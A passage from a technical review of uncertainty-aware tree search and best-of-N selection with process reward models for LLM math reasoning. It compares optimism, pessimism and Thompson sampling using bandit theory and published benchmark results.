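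Another way to deal with an imperfect scorer is to let the search undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how a scorer's errors can grow during generation and proves guarantees for a method that occasionally erases text it has written. The search in Song and colleagues' theorem cannot go back, so a biased pick at one step stays in the solution.

### The size of the bound

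A sublinear rate is most valuable when T is large, but here T is the number of reasoning steps in one solution. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, solutions averaged 9 to 10 steps under most methods. With T = 10 and Kₜ = t, the main term of the bound is

2ε Σ √(2 ln t / t) ≈ 13.9ε

At ε = 0.1 this is 1.39, more than the range of the reward. A much simpler argument gives a tighter limit. If the search loses at most 1 at each step with an OOD candidate and nothing at other steps, its expected loss over ten steps is at most 10ε. The theorem's main term falls below the limit from this argument only when solutions have more than about 60 steps.

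The two propositions also do not prove that the averaged search beats greedy selection at realistic solution lengths, though it may well do so. With ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, greedy selection loses at least ε over ten steps, while the averaged search may lose up to 13.9ε. The upper bound for the averaged search drops below the lower bound for greedy selection only after about 26,000 steps.

The sublinear rate also requires Kₜ to keep growing. Song and colleagues' experiments start with seven dropout passes per candidate at every step and add more for some uncertain candidates. If Kₜ stays at 7, the main term grows as T√(ln T), slightly faster than linearly. Limiting the loss from sampling error to 0.1 at step 10 would take about 1,840 passes per candidate by the formula. By Song and colleagues' timings, running those passes one after another would take as long as generating about 100 reasoning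 steps.

In practice the sampling error is much smaller than this suggests, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores between 0 and 1. Even for the more uncertain step in Song and colleagues' MATH example, an average of seven scores has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with a bonus of 0.81 at step 10. A few passes therefore make the sampling error small, but they leave any bias in place.

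Wider search also raises ε, which the theorem treats as fixed. If each candidate independently has a 2% chance of being OOD, the chance that a step includes at least one is about 8% with 4 candidates and 73% with 64. The bound on the loss grows in the same proportion.

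## Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search: algorithm and results

The search in Song and colleagues' theorem picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB) and discards the rest. Their working method, Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search (UATS), keeps many partial solutions and uses the bound only to decide which of them to score again. The heuristic version, H-UATS, has fixed settings, while in the adaptive version, A-UATS, a small trained network changes the settings during the search.

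### One step of the heuristic version

Once the proposer has written a set of candidates, H-UATS processes them in five stages:

1. Score. It runs the process reward model (PRM) seven times on every candidate with dropout on, and computes the mean and the spread of the seven scores.
2. Split. Candidates with a spread of at most 0.003 count as in-distribution, or reliable. The others count as out-of-distribution (OOD), or uncertain.
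3. Gate. It adds the bonus 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K) to the mean of each uncertain candidate, where t is the step number and K is the number of passes so far. The candidate gets a second look if the total is no more than 0.04 below the highest mean among the reliable candidates.
4. Re-score. It divides a budget of extra dropout passes among the candidates that passed the gate, then updates their means.
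5. Expand. It divides a budget of new continuations among all the candidates according to their means.

The last two stages divide their budgets with a softmax, which gives a candidate with score s a share proportional to exp(s/ν). The temperature ν controls how strongly the shares favour high scores. Song and colleagues use 0.5 for re-scoring and 0.2 for expansion, so a candidate that scores 0.2 higher than another gets about 1.5 times as many extra passes and 2.7 times as many continuations.

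The expansion rule comes from REBASE, a tree search that Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference Scaling Laws* as a less compute-intensive alternative to Monte Carlo tree search. REBASE needs no rollouts because it uses only the PRM's scores to decide how many continuations each candidate gets. Unlike beam search, it often gives a low-scoring candidate one or two continuations.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, derive a reason for spreading the budget like this. They treat a candidate's chance of success as uncertain, with the PRM's score as the best guess, and maximise the chance of finding at least one correct solution. The top candidate should get the whole budget if the scores are certain, but if they are very unreliable, the budget should be spread over as many of the top candidates as possible, with one continuation each. REBASE's softmax therefore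 gives some protection against scoring errors without any confidence bonus.

### The gate in numbers

With seven passes per candidate, an uncertain candidate passes the gate if

(best reliable mean) − (its own mean) ≤ 0.04 + 0.3 √(2 ln t / 7)

| Step | Bonus | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

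The bonus is zero at the first step because ln 1 = 0, and it grows as the solution gets longer. In UCB1, this growth makes the algorithm return to neglected options, but it serves no purpose here because the candidates are new at every step and a larger t does not by itself make the PRM's scores less certain.

The next table shows step 5 for four candidates, with budgets of 20 extra passes and 12 continuations. The example assumes that re-scoring leaves the means unchanged. The budgets are illustrative, since Song and colleagues do not report the size of their re-scoring budget.

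| Candidate | Mean score | Group | Gap to A | Extra passes | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Reliable | – | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.88 | Uncertain | −0.08 | 13 | 6 |
| C | 0.60 | Uncertain | 0.20 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 0.50 | Uncertain | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

B passes the gate with or without a bonus, as does any uncertain candidate that outscores the best reliable one. C passes only because of the bonus. D fails, so it does not get the second look, but it still gets a continuation.

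The bonus has no effect on how the extra passes are divided. B and C have both had seven passes at step 5, so they have the same bonus, u. In the softmax,

exp((mean + u)/ν) = exp(u/ν) × exp(mean/ν)

and the factor exp(u/ν) is the same for both, so it cancels. The split of 13 to 7 depends only on their means.

After re-scoring, B has had 20 passes and C has had 14, so their bonuses now differ. But the algorithm no longer uses the bonuses, because expansion depends on the means and the next step begins with new text and seven new passes for each candidate. Unlike in UCB1, the bonus never affects a decision by shrinking.

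The optimism bonus therefore only widens the margin for a second look. At step 5, removing the bonus and raising the fixed margin from 0.04 to 0.24 would produce the same search.

### How much a second look can change

Extra passes can correct only the sampling error in the mean of the first seven scores, and this error is usually small compared with the gaps the gate allows. Song and colleagues cite a correct step with a score of 0.41 and a variance of 0.0048 as the kind their method rescues. The standard deviation is about 0.07, so the standard error of a seven-pass mean is about 0.026. Further passes would probably move the mean by no more than 0.05.

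This is the fourth step in its solution, where the gate allows a gap of about 0.23, so it would get a second look only if the best reliable candidate scored 0.64 or less. If that candidate scored 0.64, this step would get about a third as many continuations as the candidate, close to what the same softmax would have given it without the second look.

Song and colleagues also give the example of a wrong step with a score of 0.92 and a variance of 0.008. They write that UATS either lowers the priority of such a step or samples its score again. Their formulas include only the resampling and subtract nothing for uncertainty, so if the mean stays at about 0.92 after the extra passes, the wrong step gets a large share of the continuations.

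*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to determine which candidates are promising, and uncertainty to determine how many of them to expand and how far. It measures uncertainty by how much the proposer's alternative next steps differ in meaning, rather than by doubt about the PRM's scores. When the alternatives are near-duplicates, the search generates fewer continuations. This cut token use by up to 90% at similar accuracy.

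### Variance or standard deviation

The threshold of 0.003 could be a standard deviation or a variance. In Song and colleagues' notation, the algorithm compares it with the standard deviation of the sampled scores, but the number fits a variance better. They plot variances of up to about 0.012 for ordinary candidates, and even the more certain step in their misranked pair had a variance of 0.001, or a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the threshold were a standard deviation, that step and most others would count as uncertain, and the gate would often have no reliable candidate for comparison. If it is a variance, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.055 and separates their examples as they describe.

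Song and colleagues also tested whether the variance reflects unfamiliar text. They ran beam search on 50 questions from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with two proposers and two PRMs. When a proposer's text differed more from a PRM's training data, the scores varied more and accuracy was lower. This supports using dropout to detect a mismatch between proposer and PRM. The experiment does not test the harder task H-UATS faces, which is to pick out the inaccurately scored candidates from a set that a single proposer wrote.

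### The learned controller

Fixed settings are the same for easy and hard steps, so in A-UATS a small network, the controller, chooses new settings at every step. Its seven inputs are the mean, maximum and variance of the candidates' average scores, the mean and maximum of their uncertainties, the search depth, and the remaining budget.

The controller outputs six settings. Two scale the budgets for re-scoring and expansion, two set the uncertainty threshold and the fixed margin of the gate, and two set the softmax temperatures. It does not control the bonus weight, which stays at 0.3, and it cannot penalise a candidate for uncertainty.

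The controller first learns to imitate H-UATS, then improves by reinforcement learning on MATH training problems with known answers. In each of 500 rounds, it guides ten solutions to one problem. The reward for each solution is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, minus 0.05 times the share of the budget it used. If six of the ten solutions are correct and all ten use the full budget, the average reward is 0.55, so the correct solutions are 0.40 above the average and the wrong ones 0.60 below. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes choices that led to above-average rewards more likely and those that led to below-average rewards less likely.

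The controller therefore learns from the true reward during training, when the answers are available. During a search on a new problem, it uses only the PRM's scores and their spread, as the heuristic does.

### Matching the cost

Seven scoring passes take time that another method could spend generating more candidates. Song and colleagues found that generating a reasoning step, which averaged 56 tokens, took 571 milliseconds, while one dropout pass took 32 milliseconds. They therefore count one generated step as 18 passes and give every method the same total budget.

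At this rate, the first seven passes take about 0.4 times as much compute as generating a step. An ordinary search also scores each candidate once, so with the same compute H-UATS can generate about three-quarters as many candidates as an ordinary search, before any re-scoring.

The rate would be very different if it compared arithmetic operations instead of time. A language model generates one token after another, which leaves much of a GPU idle, while a PRM reads a whole text at once. Wang and colleagues counted the operations in a beam search with a 1-billion-parameter Llama proposer and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a pair that also appears in the UATS experiments. The PRM used about seven times as many operations as the proposer, so seven full passes would use about 49 times as many. On a server that keeps its GPUs busy by handling many requests at once, UATS would probably take much more GPU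 time than the ratio of 18 suggests.

The paper also uses a single rate for all its model pairs, although the proposers range from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and the PRMs from 1.5 to 7 billion.

### Accuracy against other methods

The main experiments combine five proposers from the Llama and Qwen families with three PRMs, making 15 pairs. The problems come from MATH-500 and AIME24, the 2024 AIME competition. The budgets are 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 candidate solutions.

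The baselines are best-of-N, beam search, REBASE, and two methods that aim for more varied solutions. DVTS divides the candidates into separate groups and keeps the top scorer in each. Wang and colleagues' DORA starts from REBASE's budget shares and reduces those of candidates whose text resembles many others. This keeps a line of reasoning from getting more of the budget just because the proposer generated it several times.

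The table gives averages over all 15 pairs and seven budgets, calculated from the rows of Song and colleagues' results.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| REBASE | 65.7% | 12.2% |
| DVTS | 66.5% | 12.3% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| H-UATS | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| A-UATS | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text reports that A-UATS averages 73.73% on MATH-500, 4.92 points above DORA. But the 15 table rows average 72.39%, which makes the lead about 3.6 points. The paper's other stated averages match its rows.

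H-UATS beat DORA in 29 of the 30 comparisons, although one of the wins was by only 0.01 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH-500, where DORA reached 86.33% and H-UATS 85.63%. A-UATS beat both methods in every comparison.

H-UATS's lead over DORA on MATH-500 depended on the PRM, averaging 3.2 points with Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, 1.2 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.9 with Skywork-PRM-1.5B. Part of the Math-Shepherd lead reflects DORA's weakness with that PRM, since plain best-of-N beat DORA for three of the five proposers. Against the best baseline for each proposer-PRM pair, H-UATS's average lead falls to 1.9 points with Math-Shepherd and from 1.8 to 1.3 over all 15 pairs.

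AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point lead over DORA equals about 0.7 of a problem. The consistency across pairs makes pure chance unlikely, but all 15 pairs were tested on the same 30 problems, so they are not 15 independent tests. Song and colleagues report the averages without standard errors.

An average over budgets also gives a search with 4 candidates as much weight as one with 256, so it cannot show how well a method resists over-optimisation in wide search. Song and colleagues plot the budgets separately and report that H-UATS stayed ahead of the baselines as the budget grew. H-UATS could have over-optimised somewhat and still stayed ahead, since the baselines may have over-optimised more.

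The controller's gain carried over to new model pairs. Song and colleagues trained it on four of the 15 pairs, and on MATH-500 it beat the heuristic by an average of 2.2 points on those four and 1.7 on the other eleven. Choosing the controller network on the test problems may have inflated these gains slightly. They compared six network sizes on MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-7B as the proposer and Math-Shepherd as the PRM. Accuracy ranged from 84.73% to 86.54%, and the main results for this pair use the highest figure. H-UATS scored 84.67%, so the controller's lead is 1.9 points with the best network but averages only 0.9 over all six.

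### What the ablations leave open

Song and colleagues ran an ablation on three model pairs, removing uncertainty estimation from both versions of UATS to find out how much it contributes.

| Proposer and PRM | Version | MATH-500, without → with | AIME24, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | H-UATS | 85.6% → 87.7% | 18.8% → 26.2% |
| | A-UATS | 85.5% → 88.8% | 22.5% → 28.1% |
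| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | H-UATS | 80.4% → 84.7% | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| | A-UATS | 82.2% → 86.5% | 21.4% → 26.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | H-UATS | 57.7% → 64.5% | 16.0% → 19.6% |
| | A-UATS | 61.0% → 66.6% | 16.7% → 21.5% |

The gains are substantial, but for H-UATS the comparison doesn't show how much each part of the mechanism contributes. The reduced version scores each candidate with a single pass, which removes the averaging, the split, the gate and the re-scoring together. A version that averaged seven scores and then expanded candidates as REBASE does would show how much the averaging contributes. Another useful control would give the extra passes to randomly chosen candidates.

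The size of the gains is also hard to explain. Averaging and re-scoring usually change a score only slightly. A shift of 0.03 changes a candidate's weight in the expansion softmax by about 16%. Such changes could accumulate over many steps, but nobody has measured whether they favour sound candidates often enough to raise accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

Song and colleagues describe the reduced version of A-UATS as a controller trained without the two uncertainty inputs. It scored below the full heuristic in all six comparisons, although the controller begins training by imitating that heuristic. Either the two inputs matter a great deal, or the reduced version also lacked the dropout scoring and the gate.

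Further ablations vary one setting at a time, but each setting affects more than one part of the algorithm:

- Dropout rate, from 0.01 to 0.20. Accuracy peaked at about 0.10 with the Qwen PRM and 0.07 with Math-Shepherd. With a fixed threshold, a higher rate also moves more candidates into the uncertain group.
- Initial passes, from 2 to 10. Accuracy rose and then levelled off at about 7. More passes make the means more stable, but they also shrink the bonus. At step 5, the largest gap that passes the gate falls from 0.42 with 2 passes to 0.21 with 10.
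- Uncertainty threshold, from 0.001 to 0.010. The best value was about 0.003. Song and colleagues explain that a lower threshold wastes passes on stable candidates and a higher one misses uncertain candidates.
- Fixed margin, from 0 to 0.10. The best value was about 0.04. Because of the bonus, this range changes the full margin at step 5 only from 0.20 to 0.30.

The chosen settings match the best values in these tests. The paper does not say whether the tests used problems outside MATH-500, so the settings may suit the test set slightly better than they suit new problems.

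None of the ablations isolates the effect of α, the 0.3 multiplier on the bonus. Setting α to zero would reduce the margin to 0.04 at every step and leave the dropout averaging, the split and the re-scoring in place. Song and colleagues report no such run, so their experiments do not show whether the optimism bonus improves accuracy.

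## Optimism and pessimism when the reward model is fixed

The bonus in Song and colleagues' theorem cannot change which candidate ranks highest, but a spread-based bonus or penalty can. Either may correct the ranking or make it worse, because the spread indicates at best the likely size of an error, not its direction.

### Two steps that need opposite corrections

The first two rows of the table show the misranked pair from Song and colleagues' MATH example. Song and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a correct step in unusual wording gets a low and uncertain score. The third row shows the correct step they cite, which scores 0.41. The fourth shows an invented competing step that is wrong but that the process reward model (PRM) consistently scores at about 0.45.

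| Step | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus one SD | Mean minus one SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Correct | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Correct, low score | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Wrong (invented rival) | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Greedy selection picks the wrong step in both pairs. In the first pair, optimism widens the wrong step's lead from 0.09 to 0.24, while pessimism puts the correct step ahead if the penalty exceeds about 0.61 standard deviations. In the second pair, optimism puts the correct step ahead, while pessimism widens the wrong step's lead.

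Song and colleagues want uncertainty to lower the priority of the overrated step and raise that of the underrated one. A fixed bonus or penalty cannot do both. A standard statistical remedy for the winner's curse, shrinkage, can. It pulls each score towards a typical value, and pulls uncertain scores further:

adjusted score = m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true reward of the candidates, τ is the standard deviation of their true rewards, and σ is the uncertainty of the individual score. With m = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, the wrong step in the first pair gets 0.66 and the correct one gets 0.75. In the second pair, the correct step gets 0.47 and the other step gets 0.45. Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search does not use this formula, which would need a reasonable estimate of m and a σ that reflects the reward model's actual errors.

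### One choice from old data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a gambler who can no longer experiment. The gambler has nᵢ old payouts from each arm i and must choose one arm on that evidence. The regret is the gap between the best arm's true mean and the expected true mean of the chosen arm. They compare rules that choose the arm with the highest value of

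x̄ᵢ + α / √nᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the arm's average payout. A positive α makes the rule optimistic, a negative one makes it pessimistic, and α = 0 gives greedy selection.

In the worst case, the three rules are about equally good. Let w be the margin of error for the least-sampled arm, and suppose that every average is within w of its true mean. If a rule moves each average by at most another w, every adjusted score is within 2w of the truth, so the chosen arm is at most 4w worse than the best one. This holds whether the adjustments are upward, downward, or a mixture of the two. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other rule can do much better in the worst case, because the margin for the least-sampled arm limits them all.

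The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well whenever at least one good arm has plenty of data. Optimism needs a good arm and plenty of data on every worse arm, so that no bad arm gets a large bonus. The guarantee for greedy selection requires both conditions, and optimism and pessimism also do well whenever both hold.

A short argument, which Xiao and colleagues regard as folklore, explains the strength of pessimism. Let bᵢ be the margin of error for arm i, and suppose again that all the margins hold. The chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best arm's lower bound, which is at most 2b below the best arm's true mean, with b taken for the best arm. So

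loss under pessimism ≤ 2b of the best arm

loss under optimism ≤ 2b of the chosen arm

The second line is the inequality behind UCB1, where each new pull of the chosen arm reduces its b. When the data are fixed, b stays the same, and the optimistic rule tends to choose arms with large b.

The inequality for pessimism can still fail if the chosen candidate is overrated by more than its penalty, which can happen when all members of an ensemble share an error.

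Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image two-armed problems, where any bias that lowers a rule's regret on one raises it on the other. To compare the rules, they divide the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. By that measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while optimism and greedy selection can be arbitrarily worse. But the measure favours pessimism by design, because it gives the most weight to problems where the best arm is easy to evaluate.

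### Why a larger pool favours pessimism

Suppose that m of k arms have unlimited data, the others have one payout each, and chance decides which arms are which. Optimism can get the better guarantee only if the well-sampled arms happen to be exactly the m worst. Xiao and colleagues show that pessimism therefore has the better guarantee with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

With two arms and m = 1, this is 50%. With four arms and m = 2, it is 83%, and with ten arms and m = 5, it is 99.6%. The formula compares upper limits on regret, but their simulations gave similar results for actual regret. Optimism and pessimism each won on half of the two-armed problems, and pessimism's share quickly approached 100% as they added arms.

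In a search with a reward model, the well-sampled arms correspond to familiar text, meaning text that resembles the reward model's training data. The formula then assumes that familiarity is unrelated to quality. If correct solutions tend to be familiar, pessimism has a further advantage. It would be at a disadvantage if a strong proposer wrote correct solutions in a style missing from the training data and wrong solutions that looked familiar.

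Pool size also affects how large the penalty must be. In the next example, half of the candidates are familiar and half unfamiliar. In each half, true rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scoring errors are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 0.03 for familiar text and 0.18 for unfamiliar text, as in the MATH example. The table gives the average score of the top candidate in each half, with its average true reward in brackets. For simplicity, scores can exceed 1.

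| Pool size | Top familiar candidate | Top unfamiliar candidate | Penalty that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 (0.61) | 0.74 (0.56) | 0.8 SD |
| 100 | 0.73 (0.72) | 0.96 (0.61) | 1.5 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.82 (0.79) | 1.13 (0.65) | 2.1 SD |

The familiar candidate is better at every pool size, but greedy selection usually picks the unfamiliar one, and optimistic scoring picks it even more often. A penalty of one standard deviation corrects this in a pool of 10 but not in a pool of 100. A developer who tunes the penalty on small searches may therefore find it too weak for large ones. The margin of error that Xiao and colleagues use, √(2 ln(k/δ) / n), also grows with the number of options k, though slowly.

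### When more true rewards will follow

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies a gambler who starts with old data and gets T more pulls, each returning a true payout. Pessimism is safer when T = 1, but optimism is better when T is large.

They measure loss against both the best arm and the old policy, which is the mixture of arms that produced the data. Suppose the old policy pulled arm A 99 times and arm B once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an optimistic gambler with one pull can fall short of the old policy by about 1, the whole range of the mean payouts, because B has a very large bonus after being tried only once. A pessimistic gambler can fall short by (√99 + √1)/100, or about 0.11.

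Over many pulls, optimism becomes the better strategy. If B is the better arm but its lower bound is low, a pessimistic gambler may never pull it, so the bound never rises. The loss compared with the best arm can then grow in proportion to T, whereas under optimism it grows only as √T.

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules with an exploration budget. Before each pull, it adds up three amounts:

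- how far the earlier optimistic pulls are guaranteed to have exceeded or fallen short of a safe benchmark
- the same guarantee for the optimistic pull now under consideration
- a fixed credit, c, for every pessimistic pull already made and every pull still to come

If the total is positive, OTO pulls the arm with the highest upper bound. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest lower bound, which earns more credit. On the first pull, the condition for exploring reduces to

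T × c > (lower bound of the pessimistic choice) − (lower bound of the optimistic choice)

With c = 0.02 and a difference of 0.5, OTO explores at once if it will make more than 25 pulls and otherwise starts cautiously. A larger c makes it behave more like UCB1, and c = 0 makes it purely pessimistic. Sentenac and colleagues prove that its loss relative to the old policy is nearly as small as pessimism's, and its loss relative to the best arm is nearly as small as optimism's. When the number of pulls is unknown, OTO starts with an estimate of two and doubles it each time the number of pulls exceeds it.

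Here T counts only pulls that return the true reward. A search with a frozen reward model gets no true rewards before it returns its answer, no matter how many candidates it scores. Its final choice is therefore a problem with T = 1, which favours pessimism. Earlier in the search, though, it can keep several partial solutions instead of choosing one.

### Keeping doubtful branches with Thompson sampling

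Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, try to stop beam search from discarding good partial solutions, a failure they had diagnosed in "Scaling Flaws". They add a last-layer ensemble of ten components to an outcome value model. Each component has a fixed random part and a trainable part. Training makes the trainable part cancel the random part on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text the cancellation is incomplete, so the components' predictions spread out.

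The search selects candidates by Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. It draws one plausible value model at random, scores all the candidates with it and takes the one with the highest score. Each candidate's chance of being picked therefore equals the probability, according to the ensemble, that it is the best.

If the scores in the two earlier pairs are independent and normally distributed, Thompson sampling picks the overrated wrong step about 69% of the time, compared with 100% for greedy selection. It picks the underrated correct step about 28% of the time, compared with 0%. Under Thompson sampling, uncertainty in a pair therefore lowers the leader's chance of being picked and raises the runner-up's, much as shrinkage moves their scores closer together. An uncertainty bonus would help the leader as well as the runner-up.

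Beam search has several places to fill, so Yu and colleagues repeat the draw until the beam is full, ignoring candidates already chosen. If too many draws produce only duplicates, they fill the remaining places at random. They call this method Group Thompson Sampling.

They tested it on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, examining eight candidate steps for each place in the beam. The table gives coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct final solution), averaged over three runs.

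| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, no search | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Beam search, ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Beam search, Group Thompson Sampling | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

Group Thompson Sampling raises the coverage of beam search by 4.7 points with 16 solutions but lowers it by 7.6 points with one. A beam with one place can explore only by dropping the candidate with the best estimate, while a beam with 16 places can give some to uncertain candidates and still keep the leaders.

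At 16 solutions, Group Thompson Sampling only brings search level with repeated sampling, which uses no value model. Its gain over ordinary beam search is largest when the value model has more candidates to score incorrectly. With 16 places and 256 candidates per step, it led beam search by 5.5 points.

Yu and colleagues also examined selection steps at which at least one candidate could still reach the right answer. Their method reduced the number of steps at which the search discarded every such candidate, by 14% where these candidates were scarcest and by 6% elsewhere.

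Yu and colleagues also tested optimism directly, with a search that ranked candidates by the mean plus one standard deviation, estimated from 100,000 sampled values, and kept the highest. Coverage was lower than with the ordinary value model. They think this is probably because the rule favours extremely uncertain candidates even when their average is poor. It also applies the same preference to every place in the beam, so highly uncertain candidates can take most of the places.

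Randomness may explain part of Group Thompson Sampling's success. A version that always kept the candidates with the highest probability of being best did better than the optimistic rule but worse than random draws from the same probabilities. In "Scaling Flaws", random selection that favoured high scores, without uncertainty estimates, also helped good partial solutions survive. The Group Thompson Sampling ablation did not test this kind of selection, so it does not show how much the uncertainty estimates add to randomness.

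The results come from one proposer and a fairly easy set of problems. In the paper's first version, Yu and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates were ineffective on the harder MATH problems, where the value model performed poorly. They recommend improving the value model first in such cases.

### Choosing one answer with a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use pessimism in best-of-N, where the only decision is which finished solution to return. They choose the response y with the highest value of

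r̂(y) − λ × ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Here r̂(y) is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. T(y) is the internal representation of the response after the first ten layers of the frozen reward model. P is a separate network trained to predict this representation on the language model's own solutions to GSM8K training questions, which need no correctness labels. P predicts less accurately on text unlike its training data, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is.

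Reinforcement learning researchers have long used similar prediction errors as a curiosity bonus, which encourages an agent to explore unfamiliar situations and learn from them. A frozen reward model does not learn from unfamiliar text, so Yu, Wu and Block subtract the error as a penalty instead and call the method caution. The penalized reward is only loosely a lower confidence bound, because the penalty isn't calibrated to the size of the reward model's errors.

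They generated up to 512 responses per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a general-purpose reward model instead of a PRM. The test sets were GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult tasks mostly outside mathematics. P was trained only on GSM8K questions. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512.

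| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 responses by 9.6 points and nearly eliminated the decline. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising at every step up to 512, but in its table accuracy falls 1.5 points from the peak.

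On the other two sets, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. Pessimism clearly helped there, but these results partly reflect how poor the reward model was. With a better reward model, the penalty would have less to correct and could reject more good answers.

Formatting may also explain some of the gain. The instructions required a particular format for the final answer, and many of the overrated responses didn't follow it. In one example, a long wrong solution without the required ending had the highest reward score among 1,000 responses and dropped to 996th after the penalty. Yu, Wu and Block note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer, and the penalty helps by removing those in the wrong format. A format check before scoring would separate the effect of formatting from better judgement of the reasoning.

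Their ablations on GSM8K varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the penalty alone. Accuracy at 512 responses was 71.2% without a penalty, 72.5% at a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% at 0.8. The appendix gives the weight in the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results fit only 0.8.

The choice of features also mattered. When P learned to predict the output of a random network, as in the usual version of curiosity, the best accuracy never exceeded that of the reward model alone. Among the versions of P that learned to predict the reward model's features, those that matched those features most closely reached 78% to 80% at 512 responses, while simpler versions with about twice the error reached 81% to 82%. A plausible explanation is that a very good predictor also predicts the features of unusual text, so its error no longer identifies such text.

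### What the theorem for caution assumes

Yu, Wu and Block prove that the penalty improves best-of-N in a simplified setting. They represent each response by a list of normally distributed features. The true reward depends only on a few familiar features, and the reward model weighs those correctly but also gives credit for unfamiliar features that are worth nothing. Let ρ be the standard deviation of this false credit divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N then obtains the fraction

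1 / √(1 + ρ²)

of the average true reward that a perfect scorer would obtain, measured from the average response. If the false credit varies as much as the true reward, ρ is 1 and the fraction is 71%, whatever the number of responses. With a suitable penalty, the loss stays below a constant, while a perfect scorer's reward grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The fraction obtained under pessimism therefore approaches 100%.

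The theorem explains why pessimism can do better in a large pool, but it does not reproduce the experiments' decline in true reward under ordinary best-of-N, because with normally distributed errors it keeps rising with N.

The setting also excludes cases like the correct step in unusual wording, because it assumes that unfamiliar features never add true reward. The proof assumes that P trains on text with only familiar features. In the experiments, however, P trains on ordinary output from the same language model that writes the candidates, so a flaw common in this output will look familiar and go unpenalized.

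### Exploring first and committing later

Optimism is less risky when a search decides which branches to keep than when it picks the final answer. An overrated branch takes up one place in the beam, and the search can still reject it later, but an overrated final answer makes the result worse.

The gain in coverage from keeping doubtful branches can disappear at the final choice, because

accuracy = coverage × chance of picking a correct solution when there is one

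Suppose the final selection succeeds on 90% of the problems that ordinary beam search covers. Beam search covers 85.8% of GSM8K problems with 16 solutions, so its accuracy would be about 77%. Group Thompson Sampling covers 90.5%, so it is more accurate only if the final selection succeeds on more than about 85% of the problems it covers. The success rate could fall below that if the doubtful branches it keeps also include overrated wrong answers. Yu, Li and Wang report coverage but not final accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happens.

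The search built on BetaPRM roughly combines optimism during the search with pessimism in the final choice, but these two rules can work against each other. A search may keep an unusual solution because its score is uncertain, then reject it at the end for the same reason. The early optimism helps only if the uncertainty falls before the final choice. That can happen without a true reward if the reward model scores the finished solution more reliably than its first steps. If the whole solution remains unlike the training data, the final penalty will probably rule it out even when it is correct.

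## When search can test its choices against the true reward

A search can reduce its uncertainty about a branch most directly by completing the branch and checking the result. The check may use a mathematics problem's known answer, a program's tests, an agent's observation of what its action did, or a person's label for a sample. If the search adds the result to the branch's estimate, each visit works like a pull of a bandit arm, and the argument for UCB1 applies.

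### Five failed completions

Suppose a reward model gives branch A a score of 0.9, which the search counts as one observation, and branch B has passed 4 of 10 checked completions. UCB1 starts with A, which has both the higher average and the larger bonus. The language model completes A five times, and all five completions fail the check. The table compares this search to one that instead rescores A on each visit using a frozen reward model and gets 0.9 every time.

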